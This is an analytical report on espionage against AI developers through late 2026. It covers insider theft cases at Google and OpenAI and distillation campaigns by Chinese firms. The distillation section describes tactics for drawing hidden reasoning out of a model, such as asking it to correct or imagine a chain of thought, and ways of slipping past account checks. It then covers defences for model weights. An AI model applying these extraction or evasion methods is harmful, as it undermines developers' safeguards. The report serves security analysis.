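How much secrecy is worth its drawbacks depends partly on how much foreign spies are getting now, and the public evidence on that is thin. Prosecutors seem to have won only one trial over secrets stolen from a leading AI developer, and the judge later ruled that they hadn't proved the thief meant to help a foreign government. The other recent cases are charges that haven't gone to trial, suspicions officials have shared with reporters, and a breach the victim blamed on a lone hacker.

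Cases often have much stronger evidence of theft than of state involvement, or the reverse. Prosecutors proved a theft at Google but not that a state was involved. They have good evidence of a state's involvement in the case of a Russian accused of following Palantir employees around the Bay Area, but haven't shown that he obtained any data.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he began stealing three years later, while a Chinese technology startup was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages about the hardware and software that let Google's data centers train large AI models. Some were blueprints for chips that Google hoped would give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and let it buy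 less from Nvidia. Prosecutors didn't accuse him of taking a model's weights.

Prosecutors said Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The US Department of Justice's March 2024 arrest announcement, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, alleged that he was secretly working for two Chinese companies while he did this. He had founded one of them. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office door so that he appeared to be at work.

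Google did not discover the extent of Ding's copying until he had resigned and was close to leaving the country. In December 2023, company security interviewed him about some recent uploads. He passed the interview and signed a statement that he had deleted any company files. He resigned later that month, having already booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. Google then learned that he had pitched his startup to investors there, checked his past network activity, and found that he had been copying files for about a year.

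A grand jury first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. A jury found him guilty of all 14 in January 2026, after an 11-day trial. The espionage counts required prosecutors to link the theft to the Chinese government. Their evidence included his application to a government talent program in Shanghai, in which he wrote about helping China build world-class computing infrastructure.

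Judge Vince Chhabria found this insufficient, throwing out all seven espionage counts on August 20, 2026, and upholding the other seven. His ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Before the ruling, the law firm Steptoe had listed the case as the Justice Department's first conviction for stealing AI technology to benefit a foreign adversary, but that description no longer holds.

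China may still have gained something, despite the ruling. But the evidence also fits an engineer who mainly wanted to get rich from a Chinese startup, and the charges don't describe an intelligence officer recruiting or paying him. Prosecutors had a much easier case against Yanjun Xu, the aircraft engine spy, because he was a Chinese intelligence officer and Belgian police had arrested him with his phones.

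The court scheduled Ding's sentencing on the remaining counts for September 1, and by October he was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. That month the State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Officials can impose sanctions without convincing a jury, so these add little to the evidence about Beijing's role.

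### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, an OpenAI team that searches for listening devices found a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port behind the television. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), people in that room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with government. OpenAI concluded the recorder had been there for about two days and its contents were encrypted.

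OpenAI installed a camera in the conference room, which previously had none. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) relays the FBI's claim that the camera filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who was not authorized to use the room, checking behind the television. He allegedly also left a bag containing his wallet, identification and another recorder elsewhere in the building.

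*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the employee allegedly used his wife's account to ask a chatbot about building and encrypting audio recorders, and asked a workplace tool where executives met. Forlini considers the employee's return to the room on October 5 a continued breakdown in security. It may have been one, but OpenAI had just put a camera in the room and might have wanted him to return. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

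Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They haven't charged him with espionage or trade secret theft. He has pleaded not guilty.

The case for Saudi involvement rests on Alfozan's contacts and travel plans. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports that prosecutors claim a member of the Saudi royal family was often in touch with him and repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan allegedly replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. He had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12. His wife and baby son left the United States the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official had booked.

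His lawyers have answered most of this. They say he bought the family's tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging and planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November. The military official is his wife's brother-in-law, according to the defense argument in 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

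The job offer from a royal does not show that the engineer was told to spy. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) quotes a filing in which prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, or both. They also warned that more serious charges might follow.

None had followed by late November, when his lawyer asked for his release. According to Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026), which quotes a CNBC report, the defense said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating and had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September.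 They said many involved "what may be trade secrets".

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered the engineer's release on a $1 million bond. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Tse saw "no spy story" in the case at that point. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the trial will begin on January 20, 2027. Judge Chhabria, who had found the evidence of state benefit insufficient in Ding's case, set the date.

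If prosecutors are right about the audio files, the files matter more than the device behind the television, which could have recorded only the last two or three days of September. OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. Recorded conversations fall outside those categories, so the statement could still be true, but a rival could learn a great deal from hearing executives talk freely about a training method.

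Saudi Arabia has recruited employees of an American technology company before. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* describes how two Twitter employees gave Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents. A jury convicted one of them, Abouammo, in 2022, but the other had already fled to Saudi Arabia. This history makes it reasonable to investigate a Saudi connection at OpenAI, but it isn't evidence against Alfozan.

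### The Nvidia affair

Nvidia designs the chips on which companies train most frontier models, so its executives know a good deal about what its customers are planning. US officials have investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips, was helping China get around export controls.

Ma cites reports that US officials believe China's Ministry of State Security recruited her, and that surveillance showed her passing information to Beijing. Officials don't seem to have said publicly what the information was. China denies any espionage, and Jensen Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset. Prosecutors don't appear to have charged either of them with a crime.

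Nvidia's board opened an investigation and said by mid-November that it didn't think company secrets or national security had been harmed. It reinstated Huang on November 23. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reports that the board cited input from the US government when it said his return posed no national security risk.

Huang testified to the Senate on December 3. He apologized for falling short of the company's standards and said he now believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), but lawmakers signaled they would keep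 investigating.

The board's finding is only moderately reassuring. Directors can check which files an executive opened or sent but can't reconstruct private conversations, and they had an obvious reason to want a successful chief executive back. The government's input should count for more because its agencies were reportedly watching her, but the public case against her also depends on surveillance that outsiders haven't seen.

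If the officials are right, the main target may have been Washington's plans for chip exports rather than chip designs. Ma notes that Huang kept his access to President Trump and senior officials while the intelligence agencies were raising alarms. Someone close to Huang could have learned of those plans without stealing any documents. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an approach to an executive rarely starts with a request for secrets. It might start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and by the time a security officer objects, the executive may be too emotionally involved to listen.

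### The Russian who followed Palantir's staff

The Russian state's involvement is better documented in the case of Igor D'iu. In November 2026, prosecutors charged D'iu, a Russian, with acting as an agent of Russia, conspiracy, interstate stalking and identity document fraud. The indictment doesn't name his target, but *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) identifies it as Palantir, whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. Palantir sells data and AI tools to armies and companies but doesn't train frontier models.

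D'iu allegedly got the work through Telegram and entered the United States illegally from Mexico. His handlers sent him dossiers on particular employees, listing their home addresses, relatives, strengths and weaknesses. He dressed as a delivery driver and knocked on doors to check who lived there. He photographed employees' laptop screens at cafés near the office, and he carried Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control remotely to collect data from staff nearby. The court filings don't show whether it collected any.

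He was a careless spy. Police began looking for him after he followed a woman from Palantir's office for nearly 30 miles, running a red light on the way, and she called 911. He told them he had wanted to ask her on a date. Investigators later traced him partly because he had used accounts in his own name to search Google for employees' addresses.

FBI agents found the dossiers, the equipment and $18,035 in cash at his home. D'iu told them that his handlers had said he was working for "the Motherland". This is secondhand evidence of who the handlers were, but few private clients would supply forged documents and couriers carrying $15,000 at a time to harass a company that was helping Ukraine. A prosecutor called the scheme a "state-sponsored operation", according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as ‘Foreign Agent’* (2026). D'iu has been in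 custody since his first court appearance on November 2 (Maxwell, *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers*, 2026), and no jury has heard the case.

### False names and remote workers

A foreign service can try to get its own person hired instead of recruiting an existing employee. In the filing for its November 2026 share listing, Anthropic wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic also used the filing to warn of state-backed actors and competitors pressuring staff after they join.

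Anthropic wrote that this had already happened, whereas companies list many dangers in such filings that are only possible, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A company can get into serious trouble for telling investors something false. In the quoted passage, Anthropic doesn't say how many applicants there were, who sent them or whether it hired any.

North Korea has done this on a large scale elsewhere. Its workers use stolen or borrowed American identities to get remote technology jobs, and accomplices in the United States keep the company laptops running in their homes so that the workers seem to be in the country. Steptoe summarizes an FBI video that describes the same method without naming a country.

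Most of these workers seem to take jobs to earn money for the regime, but some have also taken data. In June 2025 the Justice Department alleged that workers in one scheme had obtained export-controlled data from a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. No other public case comes as close to showing that this method works against an AI company, though the contractor was not a frontier developer.

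### The OpenAI breach of 2023

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker copied details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models.

OpenAI executives told the staff and the board about the hack in April 2023. They didn't tell the public, since the hacker hadn't taken information about customers or partners, and they didn't tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but nobody able to intercept a foreign service's messages had a chance to check. The incident prompted some of the complaints about OpenAI's security in Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board.

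### Sabotage and data poisoning

Drake warned of poisoned training data, and Harris and Harris warned of cheap attacks on data centers. Poisoning, at least, is technically feasible, as researchers have repeatedly shown in experiments where a fairly small amount of tampered training data changed how a model behaved.

No public case shows a foreign service sabotaging a frontier company's models, data or machines. The nearest known incident happened in China. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fired an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of one of its research models. The company said that its commercial models were unaffected and that reports of enormous losses were exaggerated. Nobody has suggested that a foreign government was involved, but the incident shows that a junior insider can disrupt training, which makes the idea of a foreign service using such a person less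 speculative.

Frontier models also misbehave regularly when nobody has tampered with them, so a company might well mistake poisoning for an error by its own engineers. The absence of known poisoning cases is therefore weaker evidence that none have happened than it would be for power station sabotage, which somebody usually notices.

### Has a state stolen a frontier model's weights?

No public case shows that a foreign intelligence service has stolen a model's weights. Ding took plans for chips and data centers, the alleged recordings at OpenAI contain conversations, and the hacker in 2023 copied discussions. An unnamed source cited by Harris and Harris thought China had penetrated all the leading labs, but gave no public example. Distillation doesn't require the weights.

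Weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked one of Mistral's models. There is no sign that a state was involved in either case, and both leaks became known because the people responsible published the files. An intelligence service would keep its theft secret and could run the model on its own computers for years. American officials might learn of it only by intercepting a message, as with Klaus Fuchs, or by recruiting a source.

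### Why the public record is incomplete

The known cases are a poor sample of AI espionage, because investigators catch careless people first. Chhabria called Ding's theft feeble, D'iu looked up his targets from accounts in his own name, and Alfozan allegedly left a recorder in a bag with his wallet. The cases don't show whether foreign services mostly use clumsy people or also have competent ones whom nobody has noticed, so any figure for total losses to AI espionage depends on a guess about undetected spies.

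Companies also have reasons not to disclose thefts, since the news can alarm customers and investors, invite lawsuits, and show other spies where the weaknesses are. OpenAI seems to have broken no law by staying silent in 2023, and the rules since then still leave large gaps. California's SB 53 treats the theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rules require listed companies to disclose serious cyberattacks to investors, but each company decides whether an attack is serious enough.

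Officials have the opposite incentive, since a frightening threat helps an agency win money and powers. In the announcement of Alfozan's arrest, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case showed why the president's new AI task force was so important. But Alfozan was charged with recording conversations, and the complaint didn't allege spying. Companies can also benefit from publicity. OpenAI told reporters that its own models had helped identify the device and the culprit.

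The officials may still be right. They may have intercepted messages that they can't reveal without exposing a source, and prosecutors sometimes choose a lesser charge for the same reason. But until someone produces such evidence, a confident statement that China has every lab's secrets should count as an informed opinion. Beijing's denials deserve even less weight, since it would issue them whether or not they were true.

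### The cases by target and method

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Target | Method | What the person or group got | Evidence of a state's role | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | An engineer, Ding, copied files to a personal account | Thousands of pages on chips and data centers | Judge found the evidence insufficient | Convicted of seven counts of trade secret theft; appealing |
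| OpenAI, 2026 | An engineer, Alfozan, allegedly hid a recorder | Allegedly, dozens of recordings | Alleged contact with a Saudi royal; no spying charge | Free on bond; trial set for January 20, 2027 |
| Nvidia, 2026 | Personal relationship with the chief executive | Nothing, in the board's view | Officials' suspicions; China and Huang dispute them | No known charges; Senate inquiry continuing |
| Palantir, 2026 | A hired agent, D'iu, allegedly followed staff and photographed screens | Photographs of screens; unclear whether he got other data | Fairly strong, but untested at trial | Indicted and in custody |
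| Anthropic, before its 2026 listing | Applicants with false identities | Unknown | The company hasn't said who sent them | Disclosed to investors |
| A California defense contractor, 2024 | Remote workers with stolen identities | Allegedly, export-controlled data | Prosecutors tied the scheme to North Korea | Charges announced in June 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | A hacker entered the internal messaging system | Details of the company's technology | None; OpenAI blamed a private individual | No known charges |

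## Does guarding secrets slow rival countries?

Even if American companies had prevented every theft in that table, Chinese developers could still have learned a great deal by questioning the companies' models. Tighter security, whether voluntary or compulsory, preserves an American lead, as its supporters assume, only if rivals need what it protects. Besides stealing, rivals can copy a model's answers, read published research, hire people who know the methods, work the methods out for themselves, or get more computing power.

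### What a rival gains from distillation

To distill a model, a developer writes questions in a field where its own model is weak, such as programming, and sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher. The developer then discards the bad answers and trains its own model, the student, to imitate the good ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, and one person could ask that many questions in a few weeks. They then had another OpenAI model translate the answers, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages for training one of Alibaba's models.

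The most valuable outputs include the teacher's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because this shows the student how to reach an answer. Developers usually hide the full version from customers, so distillers look for other ways to extract reasoning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says they might ask the teacher to correct a chain of thought they wrote themselves, or to grade an answer and explain the grade. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. DeepSeek also used Claude to score answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from its scores, so the scoring must be reliable.

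Distillation doesn't give the rival the teacher's weights or reveal how the American company trained it. The rival still needs a decent model of its own and enough chips to train it further. The student will probably be good at whatever the questions covered and weaker elsewhere. It may also lack the teacher's safeguards, since a distiller who wants Claude's skill in biology needn't copy its refusals to help with bioweapons. A developer that depends on a teacher will also struggle to overtake it. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

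A company cannot stop distillation by keeping its weights on an isolated computer or vetting every engineer, because the distiller uses only the answers that the company sells.

### What the companies and the government have reported

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all disclosed distillation campaigns in February 2026. Google described one that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told the House China committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models, "including through new, obfuscated methods" (Defense One). Anthropic gave the most detail, and in June it made a larger accusation, against Alibaba, in a letter to two senators (Freifeld 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

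| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Included in the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Included in the 24,000 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5, 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

The Alibaba figures work out to about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send, so Anthropic would have had little chance of noticing by checking accounts one at a time. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

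The White House statement that Feith cited was an April 23, 2026, memo to agency heads from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office. The memo named no companies. Asia Times quotes a passage in which Kratsios conceded that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies said distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

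The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. On the public evidence, the campaigns look more like aggressive commercial copying than an intelligence operation, though the Chinese military could use the resulting models.

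The advisory also called DeepSeek's claim to have trained its V3 model for $5.6 million misleading because the figure left out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had said from the start that the figure covered only the final training run. Several of the American models on the advisory's list for DeepSeek, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek had first released V3 and its reasoning model R1, so they can only have helped with later versions.

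### China's defense and the law

China's first direct reply came on July 27, 2026, in the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to how soon Chinese models appear after American ones, presumably meaning that the gap is too short for copying.

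The argument about timing is only partly convincing. A few weeks is too short to build a large model but may be long enough to teach an existing one some new skills, and MiniMax needed only a day to redirect its questions. The charge of a double standard has some merit. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Writers and artists are also suing American AI companies, saying the companies trained on their work without permission. But using an open model as its license allows is different from opening thousands of accounts under false names.

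Distillation isn't illegal in itself. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, so a distiller may be breaking a contract, but that contract is hard to enforce against a company in China. American law generally doesn't grant copyright to text without a human author, so a developer may not own the answers it sells. It also can't easily call them trade secrets once it has sold them, though the model's hidden reasoning might qualify. Export controls didn't cover distillation at scale when Osmonbekov (2026) reviewed them in June.

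US officials raised the issue of distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, the Americans warned that some of it could amount to intellectual property theft. The regulators called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but promised nothing specific.

Congress has considered a more forceful response, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill, which a House committee advanced in April, would require officials to assess such campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorize sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the administration had the power to put the accused companies on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist but hadn't used it for this purpose by mid-October.

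### Is distillation the main reason the gap narrowed?

One US official told Reuters in November 2026 that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, as calling distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

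The United States and China both have an interest in whether China is seen as mostly copying American AI or mostly inventing its own. Copying would make American export controls look more successful and give American companies a better claim to government protection, while invention would mean Chinese engineers deserve the credit.

DeepSeek's training figures support a modest version of the American claim. The company trained V3 on almost 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, so 150,000 exchanges would add almost nothing. But a later stage of R1's training used only about 800,000 worked examples, and 150,000 good ones would make a real difference there. Distillation probably matters most near the end of training, when a developer is teaching particular skills to a model that already works. If so, it could explain much of a sudden improvement in coding, but not how the company got a strong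 model in the first place.

### How companies can defend themselves

Identity checks are the most obvious defense. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it has tightened verification for student, startup and security research accounts, the types distillers exploited most. But a large gray market helps people get around such checks. Lawfare describes middlemen who make false IDs and, if those fail, travel to poor countries to recruit real people who can pass verification in person. Others run "transfer stations", which forward questions while hiding their origin. Students, professors and hobbyists use the same services, so much of the traffic has nothing to do with distillation.

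Companies therefore look for accounts that behave alike. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. The September advisory recommends flagging new accounts that hit their usage limit immediately rather than gradually. Tens of thousands of variations on a data analysis question, sent from hundreds of accounts, are also suspicious, even though the question looks innocent on its own.

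No company sees all of this traffic. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. If one developer shares the payment details and internet addresses the network uses, other developers can search their own records for them. Anthropic already shares such indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. The advisory urges wider sharing but doesn't specify who would organize it or what legal protection companies would have. The antitrust bill from Senator Banks's office would partly fill that gap.

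A company can also make its answers less useful for training a student model. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which stops customers from editing the record of a conversation to draw out Claude's reasoning. The security agencies suggest going further and quietly giving worse answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that any ordinary customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way to know. This seems a serious drawback, since a business testing a model before buying it may, like a distiller, ask thousands of similar questions.

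The only complete defense is not to sell access. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its newest models worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted them for fear that foreign military intelligence services would use them. A company that did this for long would lose most of its business.

### Have the defenses slowed anyone down?

The best evidence that guarding secrets has slowed rival countries is a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a very large model, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that new American limits on computing power could delay the release until early 2027 or later.

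This evidence is thin because it concerns one model and relies on one anonymous person, who only partly blamed the safeguards. AI companies also often miss release dates. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same month, and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size. If so, the company made up for some of the delay through engineering. Still, the report suggests that better defenses can delay a rival somewhat. That is more direct support than anyone has offered for the benefits of securing model weights or restricting staff.

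The next few months should be informative, although the causes will be hard to separate. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in October and the Commerce Department's new chip rule took effect on November 19, so supporters of either policy will be able to claim credit if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027.

### Research, hiring and independent invention

Chinese developers can read the papers American researchers publish without spying, and they also produce good research themselves. Secrecy at American companies can't stop them from using their own discoveries. Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026) cites DeepSeek's work on processing long texts, which won a best paper award at a leading 2025 conference with more than 8,300 submissions. The Chinese state owns the newspaper but not the conference that gave the award.

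Rivals can acquire unpublished knowledge by hiring people who have it. In December 2025, Reuters reported that former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, had helped build a prototype of such a machine in China. Many people who know how to train frontier models are also free to leave their employers, and a new employer may learn a great deal from them without obtaining any files.

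Independent invention is harder to measure because companies accused of copying will claim it. For example, OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and kept the training method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published a training method that worked. American officials suspected distillation. DeepSeek later said that it hadn't deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers but that its web data contained some. Either way, o1 had already shown developers worldwide that such a model was possible, and OpenAI couldn't sell the model without revealing that.

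### Computing power and the size of the gap

The United States has a very large lead over China in computing power. Feith told Congress that the best American AI chips are roughly five times as powerful as China's best. He also cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei may produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He attributes much of the lead to export controls, because they have denied China both the best chips and the equipment to make equivalents at scale. The Huawei estimate leaves out the American chips that Chinese developers rent in other countries or smuggle into China.

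The lead in capability is much smaller. Recorded Future (2025), a security firm, put it at three to six months in May 2025 and thought it was shrinking. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on some tests, according to DW. As of December 2026, the best Chinese models still seem to be some months behind. The true gap may be wider than it appears on public tests, because the leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released and distillation tends to improve exactly the skills that tests measure.

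China has stayed within months of the United States with a small fraction of the chips. Distillation, efficient engineering and rented computers must all be part of the explanation. The rented computers may matter more than anything an American company could hide. Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing would stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Chips also limit what a rival can do with distillation or theft, because it needs them to train a model on distilled answers or to run stolen weights for more than a few users.

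### How long a secret stays valuable

The value of a stolen method depends on how much time it saves the thief. Suppose an American company discovers a better way to train models in January, and a Chinese rival would have it working by July without help. If a spy delivers the method in March and the rival needs a month to put it to use, the theft saves three months, but if the spy delivers it in August, the theft saves nothing. Even a theft on the day of the discovery could save no more than six months.

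A spy who stays in place does more damage than this suggests. If the rival gets every new method working within two months of its discovery, it stays about two months behind instead of six. Each theft saves at most four months, but the rival keeps that gain until someone catches the spy.

Secrets last longest when rivals can't see them at work in a product and would need years or special equipment to reproduce them. The know-how for making advanced chips is the best example. China has wanted it for years, and the machine those former ASML engineers helped build still hadn't made a working chip when Reuters described it. The chip blueprints that Ding took from Google may also have kept their value longer than most training methods, though a Chinese company would have had trouble making the chips. Records of failed experiments probably also last, since customers never see them and a rival would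 have to pay to repeat the experiments.

Weights go out of date quickly, because a model that leads the field in January may be ordinary by the end of the year. But a thief gets all the benefit at once without having to train the model, which would matter most to a country short of chips. If the stolen model was months from release, the thief might briefly have something better than any company was selling. A company therefore has good reason to guard its newest weights closely and can loosen protection as they age.

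The value of delaying a rival by a few months depends on how the leading country uses the time. Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead could be decisive once AI systems do most AI research, because progress would then be much faster. Models that find flaws in software offer a more certain benefit. If American companies have such a model four months before a foreign intelligence service does, banks and hospitals have four months to fix the flaws it finds, and the fixes will still work after the rival catches up.

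## Can an AI company keep out a foreign state?

A company loses its few months' lead if a foreign intelligence service copies its new model as soon as training ends. A well-run company can probably stop criminals and less determined state hackers. No frontier company seems able to stop a top-priority operation by a country like China, and most don't promise to. Better security still helps because it makes theft slower, more expensive and easier to notice.

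### How a company guards its weights

Training a large model leaves copies of it in many places. Engineers save the weights at intervals so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work, and FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that each saved checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centers, that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. A company's first job is therefore to delete the stray copies and keep the rest on a few servers it can watch.

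The company then encrypts the file and keeps the keys in separate, tamper-resistant hardware, so a thief who takes a disk gets nothing useful. But the weights have to be decrypted to run the model, and on an ordinary server someone with enough control of the machine can read them at that moment. Confidential computing removes most of this risk by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the chip. The research organization RAND reported in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that its experts overwhelmingly agreed this was the right next step, although the technology wasn't yet ready for everyday use.

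Most researchers don't need direct access to the file containing a model's weights. They can query the model or adjust its training through a program that has no command for copying the weights. A second person should have to approve the few jobs that do require direct access, so that a foreign intelligence service would have to recruit two engineers, or recruit one and deceive another. A nonbinding plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) publishes with its safety policy, calls for approval by more than one person, temporary permissions and a physical security key.

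Compartmentation means dividing information so that each person sees only what their job requires. An engineer who works on the billing page has no reason to read about training methods. The company also logs who opens which files and sets automatic alerts for unusual activity. Anthropic's plan includes planting fake model weights as bait. Honest employees have almost no reason to open them, so an alert that someone has done so deserves immediate attention.

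Logs are useful only if somebody reads them in time. Google had records of Linwei Ding's copying but didn't discover its extent until after he resigned. An insider-risk team tries to detect problems sooner by combining logs with other warning signs, such as a resignation or a long dispute with a manager. Companies also try to screen out risky people before hiring them.

The remaining measures protect buildings and equipment. Guards and locked doors keep strangers away from the servers, and regular sweeps look for hidden microphones. Metal shielding contains the computers' electromagnetic emissions. Before installing chips, cables and software, buyers check whether anyone tampered with them on the way.

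A company has to do all of this reasonably well, because a foreign service can get around excellent encryption by bribing an engineer, or around careful vetting by exploiting a flaw in the login software.

### How long does it take to copy a model?

The size of the weights gives the defender an unusual advantage, because large files take a long time to copy over a slow connection. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but would need about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

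A company can therefore put a device at the edge of its most sensitive network that physically can't send data faster than this. The limit works even if nobody has noticed the thief. Stealing the weights would take 185 days using the full connection, or about 50 years if the thief used only 1% of it to avoid detection. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would cut the 185 days to about 93, but would lose some quality. Weights go out of date quickly, so even a three-month delay would make them less valuable to the thief.

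The limit has some obvious gaps:

- Two terabytes fit on a drive small enough to hide in a pocket. A slow connection doesn't help if an employee can plug in a drive and walk out, so the company also needs guards and disabled ports.
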